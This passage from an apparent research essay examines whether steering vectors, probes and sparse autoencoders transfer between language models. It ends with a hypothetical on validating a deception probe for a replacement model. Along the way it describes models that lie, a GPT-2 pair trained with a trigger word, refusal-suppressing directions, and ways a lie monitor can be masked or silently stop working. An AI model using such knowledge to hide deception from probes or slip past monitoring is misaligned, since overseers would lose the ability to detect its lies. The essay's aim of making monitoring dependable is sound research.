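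The vectors for common languages transferred better than those for rare ones. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found a similar pattern in English, where different models represent a word more similarly the more frequent it is. They attribute this to noise, since a model learns a rare word from fewer examples. But the Gemma maps were fitted on mostly English web text, so the cause here may instead be too little Czech in that text. Refitting the maps on text with more Czech would help separate the two explanations.

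Vectors for following formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models. Chen and colleagues took these vectors from the end of the prompt, after special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. They think the transfer was worse because the map was fitted on web text, which lacks these tokens. A map for a chat model should therefore be fitted on chats too.

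Probes transferred somewhat more easily. Those trained on the smaller of two small Pythia models worked on the larger one without retraining for most of eight classification tasks, but they did poorly on tasks that involved identifying programming or human languages.

### Steering from one labelled model

The two Gemma models came from the same family, but in *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) moved concepts between families, from Gemma 2 2B to models that included a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic, so people or other models can label them. Puri and colleagues wanted to avoid building and labelling a new dictionary for every model.

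They ran 500,000 short texts through both models, recorded the highest activation of each neuron and feature over each text, and fitted a Procrustes rotation.

The comparison with Llama's own steering vectors used ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. For each, Puri and colleagues generated between 136 and 171 example texts and contrasted their average activation with that of the other concepts' texts. They did this once in Llama and once in the Gemma dictionary, and moved the second vector to Llama. A language model then judged how often the steered text expressed the concept. If the share is $r_0$ without steering and $r_\lambda$ at steering strength $\lambda$, the faithfulness score is

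$$f = 100\times\max_\lambda\frac{r_\lambda-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

A concept that appears in 10% of texts without steering and in 40% at the best strength has a score of 33.

| Llama layer | Llama's own vectors | Vectors moved by Procrustes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |
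| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 2.5 |

On average, the moved vectors trailed Llama's own by 5.6 points and kept 85% of their effect. The gap grew to about 13 points when each set was used at its best layer (51.1 for Llama's own, 38.4 for the moved ones), which is where someone who wanted the best result would steer.

The choice of map affected the results more than moving the vectors between models did. Four other ways of relating the models gave averages between 4.6 and 11.5, and ordinary linear regression was the worst. The ratings also covered only whether the concept appeared, not whether the text still made sense. They give little evidence about vectors meant to make a model honest, which is very different from making it mention gardening.

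### Features and refusal after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder's whole dictionary of features is harder to move between models than a single direction. Chen and colleagues moved an autoencoder from the smaller Gemma to the larger one without further training. The moved autoencoder left 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 21% in its original model. One reason is that the smaller model's layer has fewer neurons, so the moved features can't represent every direction in the larger layer. Still, when the researchers moved an autoencoder between the two Pythia models and trained it further, reaching about 90% explained variance took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

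Fine-tuning often does less damage. Tsatsos summarises three studies of what it changes:

- Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting text, against 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model.
- Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and that the features responded in different patterns after fine-tuning. A label written for the base model may therefore no longer fit, even if the reconstruction is good.
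- Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the way a model computes refusals depends on the method used to fine-tune it, and that some methods create a distinct mechanism. Two chat models with the same base could refuse the same requests for different internal reasons. A direction that suppresses refusal in one needs a new test in the other.

A feature transferred to another model may keep its original function and also gain a new one. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that in effect switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by directing it to the first token of the text. When transferred to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched off one head but had the opposite effect on another. Checking which inputs activate the feature wouldn't have revealed this.

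### Did any score predict success?

Tsatsos tested whether the angle between the safety directions of the base model and its successor was related to the change in AUC. The angles ranged from 17° to 35° and showed no clear relation to that change. Thirty-eight other directions, based on labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the R1 versions.

A little geometry shows why the angle had so little effect. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

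$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both groups of activations are round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. With an AUC of 0.90 to begin with, a turn of 30° lowers it only to 0.87, while a turn of 60° would lower it to 0.74. The real probes did better than this rule predicts. On the R1 versions, they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, compared with predictions of 82% to 86%.

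The study shows that a probe can still work after a turn of 35°. But every transfer succeeded, so the study could not test whether the angle predicts failure.

The Gemma experiment gives a more general reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues used SVCCA to choose which layers to connect, and the chosen pair had the same score for all 20 languages. But the success rate for steering the larger model with vectors from the smaller one ranged from 0% to 83% across those languages. No single score for a pair of layers could have predicted which languages would work.

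Measures of how well a map preserves a concept don't seem reliable either. In Puri and colleagues' study, one of the weaker maps was good at finding the Llama neuron that matched a description, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.80 at layer 19, where 1 means that the right neuron always came first. Another map reached only 0.25 but steered better at that layer, with a faithfulness of 16.5 against 4.9. This comparison is only suggestive, because the retrieval test used neurons inside the layer and the steering test used the residual stream.

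A score aimed at the property in question should do better. For example, Harvey and colleagues' framework can measure how closely two models' readouts of a chosen target agree. But this requires labelled cases in both models, which could be used to test the probe directly.

### Which sameness matters?

Outputs are the most useful thing to compare when deciding whether to release a model, because a model affects people through what it writes and does, and outsiders can compare outputs without access to activations. However, the failures that matter most for safety may occur on inputs that nobody thought to try. The BERT copies' results on HANS are a mild example.

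An auditor who wants to monitor model B doesn't need its outputs to match model A's. If B's activations separate lies from honest answers, a probe can use them to detect lies, whatever B's later layers do. Almudévar and Ortega's definition suits this purpose because it is based on whether two layers hold the same information. But B may not use that information itself, in which case further training could remove it without changing any output, and the monitor would stop working without anyone noticing.

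Stitching directly tests whether the rest of a network can use a layer's contents, and its supporters can reply that the contents matter only if they are usable. But clustered noise can also pass this test, so a successful join is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

The best argument for comparing mechanisms is that knowing them helps us predict how models will behave in new situations. For example, of the two programs that test divisibility by nine, only the one that adds up digits could fail if addition is faulty. Models that share a mechanism should fail in the same situations, and neither matching outputs nor shared information justifies that expectation. Establishing a shared mechanism takes a lot of work, though. Researchers must understand the steps in A, find their counterparts in B and alter both, and the alterations may push the activations outside their normal range.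 The models may also share a mechanism only for some inputs.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question whether comparing activations can show that two models represent the same thing. They start from a problem posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The correlation with dogs and horses is the same in both cases, so it can't show which of these the state represents. A high similarity score doesn't help, because it shows only that another system has states with similar correlations.

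Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on its function, including what later parts of the system do with it. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they hold that a function can come from learning as well as from evolution, so the account can apply to language models. On this account, researchers should compare representations in the context of a task and study how each model uses them.

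Landau and Keren mainly argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but their argument also applies to probes. A "deception" probe may respond to lies, to role-play and to long prompts, and its accuracy on one test set won't show which of these the state represents. A drawback of their view is that the question "do these models represent the same thing?" has no answer until someone names a task, and they don't offer a measurement that would answer it even then. A monitor might not need such a measurement. A smoke alarm is useful because its signal reliably accompanies fire, whatever the signal represents. But a correlation is reliable only while the conditions behind it last, and replacing the model changes those conditions greatly.

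### A hypothetical decision about a deception probe

Suppose a company has validated a deception probe on model A, where it catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. The company wants to use the probe on model B. The two models have a CKA of 0.95 at the probe's layer and give the same answer to 95% of ordinary prompts. The question is whether these invented figures justify relying on the probe for model B.

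The output agreement is almost no evidence about whether B lies when A does. If A lies on 1% of ordinary prompts, B could behave differently on all of that 1% and the models could still agree on the other 99%. The same answer can also be a lie in one model and an honest mistake in the other. Nyoma built such a pair from GPT-2, training one model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared and the other only on wrong answers. They gave the same wrong answers, but a measure of how widely the activations spread was about twice as high in the first model, though its prompts also contained the trigger word.

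The CKA also doesn't show that B has the direction the probe uses. Suppose the two layers share 50 directions of equal variance, and A has one more, with a tenth of the variance of each shared direction, that separates lies from honest answers. If B lacks it, CKA is still 0.9999. On ordinary prompts, which contain few lies, activations may hardly vary along this direction.

It's also uncertain what the probe detects in A. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers four explanations for why probes with nearly perfect initial results can later fail:

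- The model can easily mask the signal.
- Deception involves several directions, and the probe captures only part of them.
- The probe detects something that usually accompanies deception.
- The training examples were too narrow.

Under the last two, the probe could pass a repeat of A's validation test on B and still fail in use.

The company should run these tests before relying on the probe:

1. **Collect lies from B.** Find questions that B answers correctly when asked plainly, then give it a reason to answer falsely and keep the cases where it does. Labels copied from A won't do. Add honest answers to prompts of the same length and style, honest mistakes, and fiction that B writes on request.

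2. **Fix the method.** If B isn't a fine-tuned version of A, fit a map on texts that include chats. Choose the layer before scoring any lies.

3. **Compare several detectors on the same cases.** Besides A's probe, use a probe trained on some of B's lies and tested on the rest, a classifier that sees only the text, and a random direction. The table gives some possible AUCs, also invented.

| A's probe on B | B's own probe | Text only | Likely reading |
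|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | The probe has transferred, at least for these kinds of lie. |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 | B has a usable direction, but A's probe misses it. Use B's own. |
| 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | The probes may be reading the wording. Collect better-matched cases. |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | No linear probe works here. Check the labels and try other layers. |

4. **Set a new threshold on B.** Among 100,000 answers that include 100 lies, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms for 90 lies caught. At 5% there would be about 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent honest answers with no alarm at all, none of them used to set the threshold. If the probe catches 50 lies out of 50, it might still miss up to 6% of them.

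5. **Try unfamiliar kinds of deception.** Leave some kinds out of every earlier step, such as lies that B invents to win a game, or false claims about its own work. Test them in other prompt formats and languages if B will meet those in use.

6. **Intervene if the argument depends on mechanism.** If the company expects the probe to keep working because it reads something B uses when it lies, it should change the activations along that direction and see whether B lies less. A random direction of the same strength is the control. A failure here, like Nyoma's, doesn't rule the probe out as a detector, but it removes that reason for trusting it in new conditions.

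Until the company has run at least the first five tests, it can treat an alarm as a reason to check an answer more closely, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty. Transfer may also save less work than expected, because the labelled lies from B that are used to validate A's probe could also be used to train a probe for B. A's probe is most useful when the company can collect enough of B's lies to test a probe but not enough to train one.
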